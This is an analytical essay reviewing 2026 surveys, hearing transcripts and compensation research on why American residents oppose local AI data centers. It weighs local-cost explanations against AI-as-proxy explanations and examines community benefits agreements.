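Land use, infrastructure, electricity, water and other utilities were the most common topics, and each came up in roughly 25% to 40% of the meetings. Jobs and taxes came up in about 20% to 30%, and noise and traffic in 10% to 15%. Speakers were most favorable when they talked about economic development and most hostile when they talked about air quality and noise.

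In meetings where only officials spoke about data centers, favorable remarks led hostile ones by almost 25 percentage points. Where members of the public made more than three quarters of the remarks, hostile ones led by about 60 points. Both figures exclude neutral remarks. The researchers conclude that residents are less supportive than officials, and the gap is too large for labeling errors to explain. But these figures compare different meetings. An officials-only discussion may be an early briefing on a project the public hasn't heard of, while a crowded hearing usually concerns a project that has already upset people. Some of the 85-point gap is therefore probably due to differences in the projects and timing, not the speakers.

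*Real Fears, Travelling Facts* (Adhikari, 2026), written for GatherGov, a company that tracks local government meetings, found the same divide in 3,332 mentions of Google, Amazon and Meta data centers between March and May. Members of the public were negative in 77% of their mentions. Officials were negative in 24% of theirs and neutral in two thirds. The most common complaints were about electricity and rates (729 mentions), infrastructure (680) and water (560). Favorable remarks were mostly about jobs, infrastructure investment and tax revenue. In El Paso, Texas, 99% of the mentions were negative and the main worry was water, while people in Hermantown, Minnesota, where the unnamed company behind the proposal turned out to be Google, were angry about secrecy.

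Adhikari also noticed that speakers in distant towns kept citing the same case, an Amazon data center in Morrow County, Oregon. In March 2026 Amazon paid $20.5 million to settle a lawsuit over nitrates in the groundwater there, without admitting guilt. Amazon was one of 17 defendants, and the state had identified the contamination by 1990, before the first data center opened in 2011. Cooling the data centers concentrates nitrate already in the water, but no official health study has linked the data centers to illness. Yet a speaker in Kansas told county commissioners that the nitrates had caused rare cancers and miscarriages, and Michigan legislators heard that the data center had caused "a 46% increase in rare cancers." At their March meeting, council members in Hermiston, Oregon, next to Morrow County, discussed adding a public safety fee to Amazon's contracts and did not mention cancer.

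Someone who repeats the Morrow County story may sincerely fear for her own water, but her fear doesn't come from experience with a data center. Dokshin's distant letter writers were similar in this respect. So when residents talk about water, it is hard to tell how many have a particular local risk in mind and how many are repeating what opponents elsewhere have said.

### What people say in surveys and online

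In April, Gallup asked members of its panel to explain in their own words why they favored or opposed a data center in their area. Half of the opponents mentioned its use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 22% mentioned quality of life, 20% the cost of living, 16% pollution and 14% a generally negative view of AI. Another 13% had specific worries about AI, such as misuse or loss of privacy, and 12% worried about jobs or about AI replacing workers, according to Zeale's *Gallup finds most Americans oppose building AI data centers near them*.

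Respondents could give several answers, so the share who mentioned AI is between 14% (if the same people gave all three AI-related answers) and 39% (if nobody gave more than one). Masley's estimate of at most a quarter assumes a lot of overlap. Some respondents may also have left out AI and given only their other objections, because Gallup's question had already described the building as one that would support AI.

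The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, surveyed more than 3,200 adults. Asked to explain their views, opponents most often used the words "water," "resources" and "environment," while supporters used "jobs," "community" and "future." Respondents also rated how far each of five listed factors, including AI development, had influenced them, and close to 80% of both opponents and supporters said that all five had. AI was therefore a minor theme in people's own explanations but a common one when the survey listed it. People readily agree that any sensible-sounding factor mattered, so the ratings probably overstate AI's influence as much as the explanations understate it.

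*The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) examines opinions people volunteered on Reddit, in 798 posts and 102,328 comments, mostly from 2025 and January 2026. A language model classified 31% of the posts as against data centers, 12% as in favor and 57% as taking no side. The posts against drew 8.5 times as many comments as the posts in favor. About 43% of the opposing posts were about scarce resources, 34% about contested approvals and secrecy, 13% about political campaigns such as Bernie Sanders' call for a pause, and 8% about who profits and who pays.

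Secrecy is much more prominent here than in Gallup's answers, which gives some support to the process view. The 43% is less informative because the researchers told the model to classify any post expressing concern about water or electricity as opposed, so a person who worried about water but still wanted the data center could count as an opponent. The sorting also used the model's short explanations of the posts instead of the posts themselves, and some posts were about Canadian projects.

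In all of these sources, people talk about resources more than about AI. In the Milltown survey, which asked voters about particular concerns, 67% were concerned about rising energy bills, 59% were concerned that the gains from AI would go mainly to corporations, and about half were concerned about the local environment. The concern about corporate gains is about both AI and money, and most lists of reasons have no category for it.

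### Why stated reasons are weak evidence of motive

Opponents who care about AI have a legal reason to talk about land use instead, and how strong that reason is depends on the kind of decision. A board ruling on a conditional use permit acts somewhat like a court, because it has to apply the standards in the ordinance, such as adequate water and roads and compatibility with neighboring properties, to the evidence. In most states a judge can overturn a refusal based only on the number of people who objected or on their general fears. The chair of the hearing often tells speakers to keep to the standards.

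An elected board usually has much more freedom when it decides a rezoning. Most state courts treat rezoning as lawmaking and uphold the vote if the board could reasonably have thought it served public health, safety or welfare, a test that dates to the Supreme Court's 1926 decision in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty*. A council that refuses to rezone a farm for a data center doesn't have to prove that the project would dry up nearby wells. Even so, a council that expects a lawsuit has good reason to cite noise and traffic instead of AI.

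Cell towers show how this kind of rule can distort a debate. The federal Telecommunications Act of 1996 bars local governments from refusing a tower because of the environmental effects of its radio emissions if the emissions meet federal limits. Residents who fear the radiation therefore have a reason to object instead to the tower's appearance or its effect on home prices, and phone companies have accused boards in court of using such objections as a pretext. No similar statute covers AI, but speakers at a data center hearing have a similar but weaker incentive.

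The way researchers sort the reasons can hide motives too. Rauh and colleagues gave their model a fixed list of topics, from water and noise to taxes and land use, with no category for concern about AI. If a speaker said that AI would put her son out of work, the model could have recorded it under jobs or left it out. The study therefore can't show that residents rarely talk about AI. The list also has little room for complaints about process. Its one code for unfairness combines how officials choose a site with who gets the benefits, and the published results leave that code out.

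People may also be wrong about their own reasons. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. When asked why, they talked about quality, and none mentioned position. Similarly, a person whose dislike of AI affects how she sees a data center could honestly say she opposes it because of concerns about water.

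The reasons people give may differ from the ones researchers infer. Only about one in five opponents in Gallup's survey mentioned quality of life, but it was by far the strongest predictor of support in the Harvard/MIT survey that the Salata Institute described. The surveys were several months apart and asked different questions, but people may also find it easier to name a water or power problem than to describe how a place would feel to live in.

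People who speak at hearings are not typical residents. Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer studied the minutes of housing hearings in Massachusetts and found that speakers were older, more often male and more likely to own their homes than other voters. Only about 15% spoke in favor of the new housing, although more than half of voters in the same towns had backed affordable housing in a 2010 referendum. *The Democratic Deficit in Wind Farm Siting* (Bray, 2018) examined whether a committed minority speaks up more effectively than a mildly favorable majority when wind farms are proposed in England.

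Speakers can also differ politically from their neighbors. In a rural New York town that debated a fracking ban, Dokshin found that residents' financial interests affected whether they spoke up, but their political identity mattered far more. Adhikari found that a growing number of organized groups appear repeatedly at data center hearings, including local chapters of national groups such as Honor the Earth. Their members have often read about other towns' cases and know which arguments work.

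Public hearings on housing misrepresented how many people were opposed. This is less of a problem for data centers, because polls also find that a majority oppose building one nearby. The reasons people give at hearings are harder to generalize from, because the transcripts mostly record practiced campaigners, whose reasons may differ from those of neighbors who have never attended a meeting.

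## Does it matter that the building is for AI?

The reasons people give are weak evidence of their motives, so a more direct test is to vary the stated purpose of a data center and see whether support changes. Researchers can also compare support for a data center with support for a facility unrelated to AI, or follow the same people over time to see whether their opposition grows along with their worries about AI. Pollsters and universities tried all three methods in 2026.

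### The same building with a different purpose

In August, Public First and the think tank ITIF asked 2,007 American adults online whether they would support or oppose ten kinds of project in their community. The list included a data center but didn't state its purpose. Public First also asked whether people wanted more of certain things built in America, and that question did state what the data centers were for. The table gives four answers to each question, from ITIF's published results.

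| Question | Project | Support | Oppose | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In your community | Warehouse | 44% | 23% | +21 |
| In your community | Office complex | 35% | 25% | +10 |
| In your community | Power plant or electric infrastructure | 35% | 33% | +2 |
| In your community | Data center | 26% | 46% | −20 |
| More in America | Data centers for online banking, video streaming and photo storage | 42% | 24% | +18 |
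| More in America | Data centers for storing government data | 37% | 26% | +11 |
| More in America | Offices for a new AI laboratory | 34% | 29% | +5 |
| More in America | Data centers for training AI models | 31% | 33% | −2 |

Net support for building more data centers was 20 points lower when their purpose was training AI models than when it was banking, video and photos, with support 11 points lower and opposition 9 points higher. ITIF said in its press release that a majority supports data centers for banking, video and photos, but the figure is 42%, and about a third of respondents took neither side. People react to other purposes too. Net support for data centers for government data was 7 points lower than for banking, video and photos, and 13 points higher than for AI training.

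A data center's purpose mattered twice as much to people who planned to vote Democratic in the midterms as to those who planned to vote Republican. When the purpose was AI training instead of banking, net support fell 26 points among Democrats, from +14 to −12, and 13 points among Republicans, from +35 to +22. Among the youngest adults, it fell from +16 to −7.

Part of the drop may be a reaction to the size and power use of AI data centers, but that explanation mostly doesn't apply to an AI laboratory's offices, which use little power or water and make little noise. Yet on the national question, net support for the offices was only +5, lower than for non-AI data centers that store government data or handle banking.

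Public First didn't ask about an ordinary technology company's offices, so we can't know exactly how much AI lowered the score for offices. The closest figure is the +10 for an office complex in the respondent's own community. People usually like a project better somewhere in the country than near their homes, so ordinary offices would probably have scored at least +10 nationally. That suggests AI lowered the score by five points or more.

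### Why the two gaps can't be subtracted

The local and national results shouldn't be combined to estimate how much of the preference for a warehouse is due to AI. A warehouse beat a data center by 41 points locally, and a data center for banking beat one for AI training by 20 points nationally. Treating the 20 points as part of the 41 would attribute about half of the warehouse's lead to AI and the remaining 21 points to the building's other features, but the two margins come from different comparisons.

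The subtraction works only if a data center's purpose matters as much near home as it does nationally, and if everyone who answered the local question pictured one that trains AI. If the first condition holds but half of the respondents pictured banking instead, the local score of −20 would be the average of −30 for AI training and −10 for banking, and AI would account for 10 of the 41 points. If purpose makes no difference near home, AI accounts for none of them.

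The questions are also worded differently. Public First asked about one project in the community but about building *more* nationally, and a person can think the country has enough data centers without minding any particular one. It also didn't ask about warehouses nationally, so the two questions share no project that could serve as a baseline.

Mentioning AI had a much smaller effect in Change Research's April wording test. It lowered net support for building data centers nationally from −14 to −20 and barely changed answers about building them locally. If half of the 2,702 voters saw each version of the question, chance alone could produce a gap of almost four points in the share opposed nationally, about the size of the gap the firm found.

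The smaller effect may be because many people already thought of AI when they heard "data center" by April, so omitting the word changed little. Public First's survey named other purposes, which gave people something else to picture. If respondents rated all the purposes in one list, they could also have rated AI lower by comparison, which a neighbor judging a single proposal wouldn't do. The effect of AI on national support is probably between the 6 points found in one survey and the 20 in the other. The only direct test of support for a data center near home found almost no effect, which is some evidence against the proxy view.

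Public First also reported that people who think AI is bad for society were considerably more opposed to data centers. They were more pessimistic about other kinds of development too, but the gap between them and everyone else was far wider for data centers. So a general dislike of development can't fully explain why they oppose data centers. They may oppose them because of their opinion of AI, or a bad experience with data centers may have lowered their opinion of AI.

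In the same survey, water use mattered most when people chose between possible data centers, ahead of permanent jobs. This seems to fit the local-cost view better than the proxy view, but the evidence is weak because people had to pick one of the data centers. Someone who dislikes AI couldn't reject both, and would probably pick the one that uses less water.

### Warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills

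The University of Virginia's National Security Institute asked a politically representative sample of 809 adults how they would feel about having a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant, a landfill or a data center built within ten miles of home. It asked each person about only one of these, chosen at random, which makes the comparison more reliable because nobody could adjust an answer about data centers to fit an answer about warehouses.

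People liked warehouses most, then nuclear plants, then data centers, and landfills least, according to *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026), an article on the university's research news site. Cole gives the ranking without scores, so the size of the gaps is unclear. With about 200 people per facility, chance alone could produce a ten-percentage-point gap between two facilities in the share opposed. The gap between nuclear plants and data centers is still plausible, because Gallup found one of 18 points in March. It also marks a change from the Harvard/MIT survey of November 2025, in which people judged data centers much like other industrial projects.

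The researchers chose the three other facilities because each resembles a data center in some ways and differs in others. People associate warehouses with a big technology company, Amazon, but a warehouse employs many more people and uses fewer resources. Nuclear plants have obvious hazards but no link to big technology companies, and landfills are clearly necessary.

Respondents then estimated how much the facility would benefit themselves, their neighborhood, their town or city, their state and the country. Willingness to accept a facility depended largely on the expected benefit to the town, and data centers ranked lowest on local benefits. People expected a data center to benefit the country almost as much as a nuclear plant would. The data center was the only one of the four facilities whose expected benefits grew with distance from home.

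We would expect this if people were weighing local costs and benefits. If they mainly objected to AI, we would expect them to doubt that a data center would do the country much good, since AI's effects on jobs or children reach everywhere. The finding is not decisive, because some people may dislike AI and still think it will help the national economy, but it supports the local view more than the proxy view.

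The thoughts people wrote down while judging the facility support the same conclusion. About a third of those who considered a warehouse mentioned jobs, always favorably. Only 15% of those who considered a data center did, and a fifth of those who did, about six people, were skeptical. Cole reports that respondents judged warehouses and data centers by their economic benefit to the town, and nuclear plants by their safety.

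The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) nonetheless concluded that people who judge a data center "are passing judgment on the AI industry at large." Its main evidence is a set of questions about the companies behind each facility. Respondents rated whether the builder would break promises, alter facts to get what it wanted, or hurt the community to get ahead. They rated data center developers worst and warehouse builders best. Since people associate both kinds of building with big technology companies, the researchers inferred that the AI industry has become a worse villain than Amazon. In Kutner's public radio report, *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers* (2026), Maura Austin, one of the researchers, described people as "channeling that resistance into data centers."

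The study's design can't support that inference, because the four facilities differ in jobs, noise, land, power use and much else, and the researchers never varied whether the data center was for AI. Distrust of developers could come from the non-disclosure agreements and hidden buyers that the process view emphasizes, or from a belief that developers exaggerate how many jobs they will create. Cole similarly suggests that people see data center builders as opportunistic because they bring few local benefits. If so, the distrust is about what the community gets from the project and would not show a hidden objection to AI.

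Distrust of companies seems to be part of the opposition, whatever its source. In Third Way's online focus group with swing voters, most participants were open to a data center if they believed their community would get the promised benefits, but they didn't trust the companies to deliver them. People who objected to AI itself would have less reason to change their minds over local benefits.

A cleaner experiment would describe the same building to everyone, including its owner, size, electricity and water use, number of jobs and distance from houses. A random half of the respondents would learn that it will train AI models, and the other half that it will process hospital and bank records. If people believed the figures, any difference beyond chance would be due to AI. Detecting a ten-point gap reliably would take about 400 people in each group. Two more groups could judge an office building,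 one with an AI laboratory and one without, which would show whether people dislike AI in any building or mainly in a data center.

### Rising opposition and steady views of AI

If worry about AI causes opposition to data centers, growing opposition should come with growing worry. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania tested this by surveying 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20, 2026, and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19. 1,241 people took part in both surveys.

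*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's report of the full results, shows that opposition to new data centers "in your area" rose from 49% to 61%. The rise came entirely from strong opposition, which grew from 31% to 44%. The share somewhat opposed slipped from 18% to 16%, and support fell from 21% to 14%. Among the people interviewed twice, opposition rose by 12.5 points, with a margin of error of about 3.5, so a more hostile second sample can't explain the rise.

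Their views of AI barely moved. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years was 42% in spring and 39% in summer. Among people interviewed both times, it fell by 1.4 points, well within the margin of error. In the same group, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 3.4 points, just within the margin of error.

The question about data centers didn't mention AI, but it was part of a survey about AI, so respondents probably had AI in mind when they answered it. Even so, the two opinions moved separately.

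How much people used AI made little difference to opposition either. In the summer, 64% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month opposed a local data center, compared with 60% of those who had used it many times or almost every day. Heavy users were much more hopeful about AI, with 29% expecting it to harm the country compared with 54% of non-users. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who worked on the survey, said this optimism had "clear limits" and disappeared when people considered privacy, jobs or a nearby data center.

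A substantial link between opposition and views of AI could produce almost the same figures, so they don't prove that opposition has nothing to do with AI. Suppose that 80% of people who expect AI to harm the country oppose a local data center, and 50% of everyone else does. Given the shares of non-users and heavy users who expect harm, 66% of non-users and 59% of heavy users would be opposed, a gap of seven points. Annenberg found a gap of four points, and with 253 non-users and 483 heavy users, the margin of error on that gap is about ten points.

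Heavy users also share some of the public's fears about AI. Fifty-seven percent expected it to hurt employment, compared with 58% of non-users, and 69% expected it to hurt privacy, compared with 68%. If people oppose data centers because they fear for their jobs or privacy, heavy users should be about as opposed as non-users, and they are. Annenberg also found that how much people used AI in the spring did not predict whether they opposed data centers in the summer, but this finding has the same weakness, because someone who uses AI at work every day may worry about it more than someone who never does.

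### Two explanations for the same trend

Views of AI stayed flat, which is good evidence against the claim that growing worry about AI turned the public against data centers in 2026. Seb Wride of Public First made roughly that claim in August when he said the opposition reflected "growing concern about AI in general." Annenberg's figures cover only four months and one broad question about AI's effect on the country, so worry could have grown over a longer period or in ways the question missed. But opposition rose by 12 points in those four months, and if growing worry about AI had caused that rise, opinion of AI should have worsened at least a little.

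People's beliefs about data centers themselves are a more likely cause, because they shifted as opposition rose and views of AI did not. Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* reports that the shares of Americans who thought data centers raise electricity bills, deplete the water supply and harm the planet all rose significantly between January and July. Wride told a webinar that people's views of the local impact were shifting, and that it was unusual for attitudes to move so far in six months. At Pew, Kennedy found a similar shift in views of how data centers affect the environment and home energy costs.

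These results also fit the proxy view's answer, that people who already worried about AI had found a new way to act on that worry. Opposition would then rise while views of AI stayed flat. Worried people might also be quicker to believe bad news about water and bills, so their concern about AI could partly explain the change in those beliefs.

Annenberg's results by age give a rough way to compare these explanations. If people already worried about AI found a new outlet in opposing data centers, opposition should have risen most in the age groups that were most negative about AI in the spring.

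| Age | Expected AI to harm the country, spring | Opposed a local data center, spring | Opposed, summer | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 53% | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| 30–49 | 47% | 52% | 60% | 8 |
| 50–64 | 36% | 45% | 58% | 13 |
| 65 and over | 32% | 41% | 57% | 16 |

Younger adults were more negative about AI and more opposed to data centers in both surveys, so worry about AI may help explain who opposed data centers at first. But opposition rose most among people over 65, who were the least negative about AI. It also rose slightly more among Republicans (15 points) than among Democrats (12), though fewer Republicans expected AI to do harm. Fewer older people and Republicans were opposed at the start, which left more room for their opposition to grow, and with a few hundred people in each group, differences of a few points mean little. Still, nothing in these figures suggests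 that the new opponents were mainly people worried about AI.

But averages for whole age groups can hide which people changed their minds. Those over 65 who did may have been the third who feared AI. Only individual answers can settle this, and the next table shows what to look for in them. Its figures are invented, but they match Annenberg's totals and assume that in both surveys about 40% of people expect AI to do harm.

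| Group | Opposed, spring | Opposed, summer, if worry about AI made no difference to who changed | Opposed, summer, if mostly people worried about AI changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to harm the country (40%) | 64% | 72% | 85% |
| Everyone else (60%) | 39% | 53% | 45% |
| All adults | 49% | 61% | 61% |

In the middle column, about a quarter of the people in each group who weren't yet opposed became opponents. In the last column, more than half of the worried people who weren't yet opposed did, compared with only a tenth of the others. The national trend is the same in both columns. Annenberg's sample of 1,241 people, each interviewed twice, is large enough to distinguish patterns this different.

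Even the pattern in the last column wouldn't prove that AI was the reason. People who worry about AI may read more news about data centers, live in different places or trust companies less. Researchers would have to compare people who began with the same beliefs about water and bills, and see whether those who feared AI became opponents more often. They would also need at least three rounds of interviews. With two, they could see that someone's opinions of electricity costs and data centers both changed between March and July, but not which changed first.

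It would help to record where each person lives and whether a developer proposed a site nearby between interviews. If data centers give people a way to act on their worry about AI, people with that worry should turn against a new proposal faster than less worried neighbors who hold the same beliefs about water and bills. If local effects are the reason, the change should depend on the project's size, cooling system and distance from their homes, and opinions of AI should make little further difference. Annenberg's two surveys can't support that comparison because only the spring survey asked about AI's effect on household utility costs, and only the summer survey asked about its effect on the environment.

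## What payments and shared benefits change

A developer can change what a town gets for hosting a data center, but not what AI does to the country. If opponents are weighing local harms against local benefits, a large enough payment should win many of them over. If they object to AI, or to officials who settled the terms in private, payment should help much less and might make things worse.

### The economic case

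Suppose a site is worth $400 million more to a company than its next-best choice because the power will arrive two years sooner. Suppose also that 20,000 people live nearby, and each would need $5,000 to make up for the noise, the traffic and the lost view, or $100 million in total. Any payment between $100 million and $400 million would leave both the company and the residents better off than if the company built elsewhere.

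In *Not on My Block You Don't* (1977), the policy scholar Michael O'Hare argued that paying the neighbors of an unpopular facility would remove their reason to fight it. He reasoned that many people each gain too little from such a facility to attend a hearing, while a few neighbors lose a lot and do attend. Massachusetts tried the idea in 1980 with a law that made developers of hazardous waste facilities negotiate compensation with the host town. Several companies proposed sites, but none built a facility.

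A payment can fail by going to the wrong people. If 200 households next to a data center each lose $50,000, they lose $10 million in total. A company that gives the city $20 million for parks has paid twice that, but each of those households is still nearly $50,000 worse off. They would be right to keep objecting, and a poll of the whole town would not show why.

### The Swiss nuclear waste survey

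The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee described a less obvious problem in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). Wolfenschiessen, a village in central Switzerland, was a candidate site for burying low- and medium-level radioactive waste. In 1993, interviewers asked 305 residents whether they would accept the repository if the experts chose their village. About 51% said yes and 45% said no.

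The interviewers then asked the same people again, but added that parliament had decided to pay every resident of the host community. They offered some people about $2,200 a year and others about $4,400 or $6,500. Support fell to 25%, and it was no higher among people offered larger sums. When the interviewers raised the offer to people who had refused, only one changed their mind. A similar survey in six other Swiss communities found a smaller drop, from 41% to 27%.

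Ordinary economic reasoning can't explain this, because adding money should not make the same repository less acceptable. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee attributed it to crowding out, which happens when a payment weakens a reason people already had for doing something. Without money, many residents seem to have seen accepting the repository as a civic duty, because the country had produced the waste and somebody had to take it. The payment led them to consider whether the deal was worth it to them, and many decided it wasn't. Similarly, a man who would gladly help a friend move house might refuse to do it for $20.

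A payment can also reduce support without weakening people's sense of duty. They may take it as a sign of danger, assuming that no one would pay thousands of dollars to the neighbors of something harmless, or as a bribe that would be shameful to accept. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee found little evidence for the danger explanation, because few residents thought that a larger payment meant a larger risk. They found more evidence for the bribe explanation. In a related paper with Reiner Eichenberger, *The Old Lady Visits Your Backyard* (1996), they reported that most people who turned down the money said they could not be bribed.

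The survey has limits. The same people answered both questions within minutes, so some may have taken the second as a test of their principles, and their answers were not binding. Wolfenschiessen's voters later approved the repository with an annual payment attached, but voters in the wider canton blocked it in 1995. By the time the village voted, it had negotiated actual terms, which may matter more than survey answers about a hypothetical offer.

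Payments are probably less likely to crowd out civic duty in the case of data centers, because few Americans think their town owes the country one, and supporters mostly talk about jobs. The bribe explanation applies more easily, since it requires only that people already distrust the company.

### When compensation works

Howard Kunreuther and Douglas Easterling asked a similar question in Nevada, where the federal government wanted to bury the country's most radioactive waste at Yucca Mountain. In *Are Risk-Benefit Tradeoffs Possible in Siting Hazardous Facilities?* (1990), they reported that tax rebates of $1,000 to $5,000 a year for 20 years did not significantly raise the share of residents who would vote for the repository. Unlike the Swiss, Nevadans did not turn against the project when offered money. How they would vote depended much more on how dangerous they thought the repository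 would be, including to later generations, than on the rebates.

*The Role of Compensation in Siting Hazardous Facilities*, a 1996 review, found that payments had worked better for landfills and prisons than for nuclear waste. It concluded that for payments to work, residents first have to believe that the facility is needed and will be kept safe. Residents who doubt either will think the company is asking them to sell their families' safety, rather than offering a fair return for a nuisance.

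By that standard, data centers should be a fairly good case for compensation, since people in the University of Virginia experiment judged them by economic benefit, while they judged nuclear plants by safety. It may be harder to convince people that the facility is needed, because someone who thinks the country would be better off with less AI has no reason to think the country needs another building to train it.

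### Payments, funds and ownership in wind power

Wind developers have offered neighbors money for decades, and Denmark turned several kinds of payment into legal rights. From 2009, developers there had to compensate homeowners whose property lost value and offer at least 20% of a project's shares to people living nearby. A separate scheme, funded by a levy on electricity customers, paid for local amenities. Jørgensen, Anker and Lassen (2020), in *Distributive fairness and local acceptance of wind turbines*, studied three Danish projects and found that the schemes did little to increase acceptance. Some residents called the money bribery. The shares were most useful to people with savings to invest, and neighbors who disliked the turbines had little interest in owning part of them.

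Shared ownership looks better where a community starts the project itself. On the Scottish island of Gigha, residents bought three turbines and used the profits for the island. Warren and McFadyen (2010), in *Does community ownership affect public attitudes to wind energy?*, found that Gigha's residents were more positive about wind power than people on the nearby Kintyre peninsula, where companies owned the wind farms. Musall and Kuik (2011), in *Local acceptance of renewable energy*, found a similar difference between two German towns. Both comparisons are weak evidence that ownership changed attitudes, because a community that raises money to buy turbines probably already liked them. Gigha's three turbines were also a much smaller intrusion than Kintyre's wind farms.

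*Compensating for Public Harms* (Mansfield, Van Houtven and Huber, 2002) found that people facing an unwanted facility often preferred public goods, such as parks or schools, to cash. This fits the bribe explanation, since a park looks less like a bribe than a check does. *Community Benefits or Community Bribes?* (Walker, Russel and Kurz, 2017) found some evidence that a payment also looks less like a bribe when public policy calls for one from every developer. Connecticut has a similar rule for data centers, which must negotiate fee agreements with their host towns to qualify for the state's tax breaks.

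### The price of support for a data center

In a June 2026 survey of Americans, the University of Virginia's National Security Institute described a technology company negotiating with the local government over a one-time tax rebate for all residents. The institute asked the 2,642 respondents who opposed a local data center or had no opinion how large the rebate would have to be for them to say they supported one. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% said it would have to be more than $1 million.

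The institute calculated that a $10,000 rebate for every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million, which implies about 24,000 residents, including children. That is about a quarter of the cost of a $1 billion data center, but only about half of one percent of the $43 billion that OpenAI's campus near Saline, Michigan, will cost, so the largest projects could afford it. But $10,000 is the median, so it would satisfy only half of the people who don't already support the project. If all of those people kept their word and no current supporter took offense at the payment, support would rise from about 18% to about 59%, with two in five residents still not in favor.

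Non-supporters with higher incomes asked for larger rebates. The median was $10,000 for those with household incomes below $75,000, $25,000 for those between $75,000 and $150,000, and $50,000 above that. This pattern makes sense if people were weighing the rebate against a burden, since a given sum matters less to someone with more money. It is harder to explain if most of them were refusing on principle and typing a random number.

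#### People who refused any price

Some respondents said that nothing could buy their support. The institute left them out of its chart of individual answers, along with everyone who asked for more than $1 million, but did not explain whether it counted them in the median or in the 22%. Excluding them could change the results a lot. If 15 of every 100 non-supporters refused any sum, and the institute took the median of the other 85, only about 43 of the 100 would accept $10,000, and the median for all 100 would be higher than that.

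*Data Center Public Sentiment*, an unsigned analysis notebook, shows how much these choices matter. It covers 2,523 responses to what looks like an early round of the same survey, though nothing in it confirms this. Respondents could type any number or skip the question. One person who strongly opposed a data center typed −$1, which the analyst guessed meant that no amount would be enough. Another 141 people asked for more than $1 billion, and the largest figure was a 1 followed by 308 zeros. With supporters counted as asking for nothing, the median was $5,000 with every answer included, $2,500 without those above $1 billion, and $1,000 without the 13% of answers above $1 million.

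In the notebook, about 16% of non-supporters asked for more than $1 million. The institute's 22% may be higher because it includes people who refused any sum, but the two samples differ, and this is only a guess.

#### Why hypothetical prices mislead

Even a careful count of the answers would not give a reliable price. Nobody in the survey was going to receive a rebate, so respondents lost nothing by asking for too much, and opponents who thought a developer might read the results had a reason to do so. People also ask for far more to accept a loss than they would pay to avoid it. *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 2002) found that they ask for about seven times as much on average. Partly for this reason, a panel of economists that advised the federal government on such surveys in 1993 recommended asking people what they would pay, which gives a more cautious estimate.

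The answers could also be too low, because the question assumed that the rebate would arrive. The swing voters in Third Way's focus group, for example, didn't trust companies to keep their promises. Someone who would accept $10,000 in a survey may oppose the same offer at a hearing because she expects the company's lawyer to find a way out of it. She may also care what her neighbors think of people who take the money, a pressure she wouldn't feel in a private online survey.

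The figures are most useful for roughly dividing the public into two groups. A large group would accept sums that a developer could imagine paying, while perhaps a fifth of non-supporters would not change their minds for any realistic amount. The survey can't show whether the second group objects to AI, to the company or to the loss of a landscape they think has no price.

### What towns have been promised

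Developers seldom offer anything near $10,000 a person. They usually make their promises in a community benefits agreement, a contract that commits a developer to specific benefits or limits for the host community. The best known is in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, where Chirisa Technology Parks plans three AI data centers on two campuses. According to the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*, the owners will put $10 million each into an economic development fund and a clean energy fund. Lancaster has about 58,000 residents, so the $20 million comes to about $345 each, or $17 a year over the 20-year agreement. The $345 is about a thirtieth of the survey's median price, and residents will receive it as public projects.

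The November draft of the City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025) ties all of the payments to the two buildings on the eastern campus. Half is due when construction loans start paying out, and half within 30 days of the computers starting up. If the developer built only one of the buildings, the funds would get $10 million. Some accounts give a total of $20.25 million, but under the draft the additional $250,000, for planning how to use the money, is an advance on the first payment.

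The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* compares ten such agreements, some of which the group obtained through public records requests. The table shows six with definite sums. The per-resident figures use 2020 census populations. Warrenton's figure uses the population of Warren County because most of that money goes to county services.

| Host | Promised payments | Per resident | Local tax breaks for the developer |
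|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20 million | $345 | None from the city |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million | $130 | 70% of property tax rebated for 20 years, worth about $529 million |
| St. Louis, Missouri | Almost $16 million | $50 | None |
| Frederick County, Maryland | More than $110 million | $400 | None |
| Warrenton, Missouri | About $79 million | $2,200 | About 75% of most equipment taxes waived for 15 years |
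| Festus, Missouri | $45 million | $3,500 | All equipment tax waived for 5 years, 95% for the next 10, 75% for 10 more |

These payments are spread over up to 20 years, so they are worth less than the same sum today. Some of the money, such as the $5 million for a new fire station in Festus, pays for services the project itself will need. Solar developers have sometimes paid more. According to Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026), Byron, New York, will receive almost $25 million over 20 years for hosting a 280-megawatt solar plant. The town has fewer than 3,000 residents, so this comes to more than $8,000 per resident.

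In some places, tax breaks matter more than community payments. In Cedar Rapids, the community fund returns about $1 for every $29 that the city expects to rebate to the developer, QTS. The Federation of American Scientists advises towns to consider tax breaks and payments together, so that a developer that saves $90 a year for ten years puts at least $900 into the fund, the amount the town needs to break even. Cedar Rapids might reply that QTS would not have come without the rebate, and that collecting 30% of a very large tax bill is better than collecting nothing. If so, the fund is a gain, but it is still a very small share of the project's value. Residents hear about the payment, which comes with a name and a ribbon-cutting, rather than the rebate.

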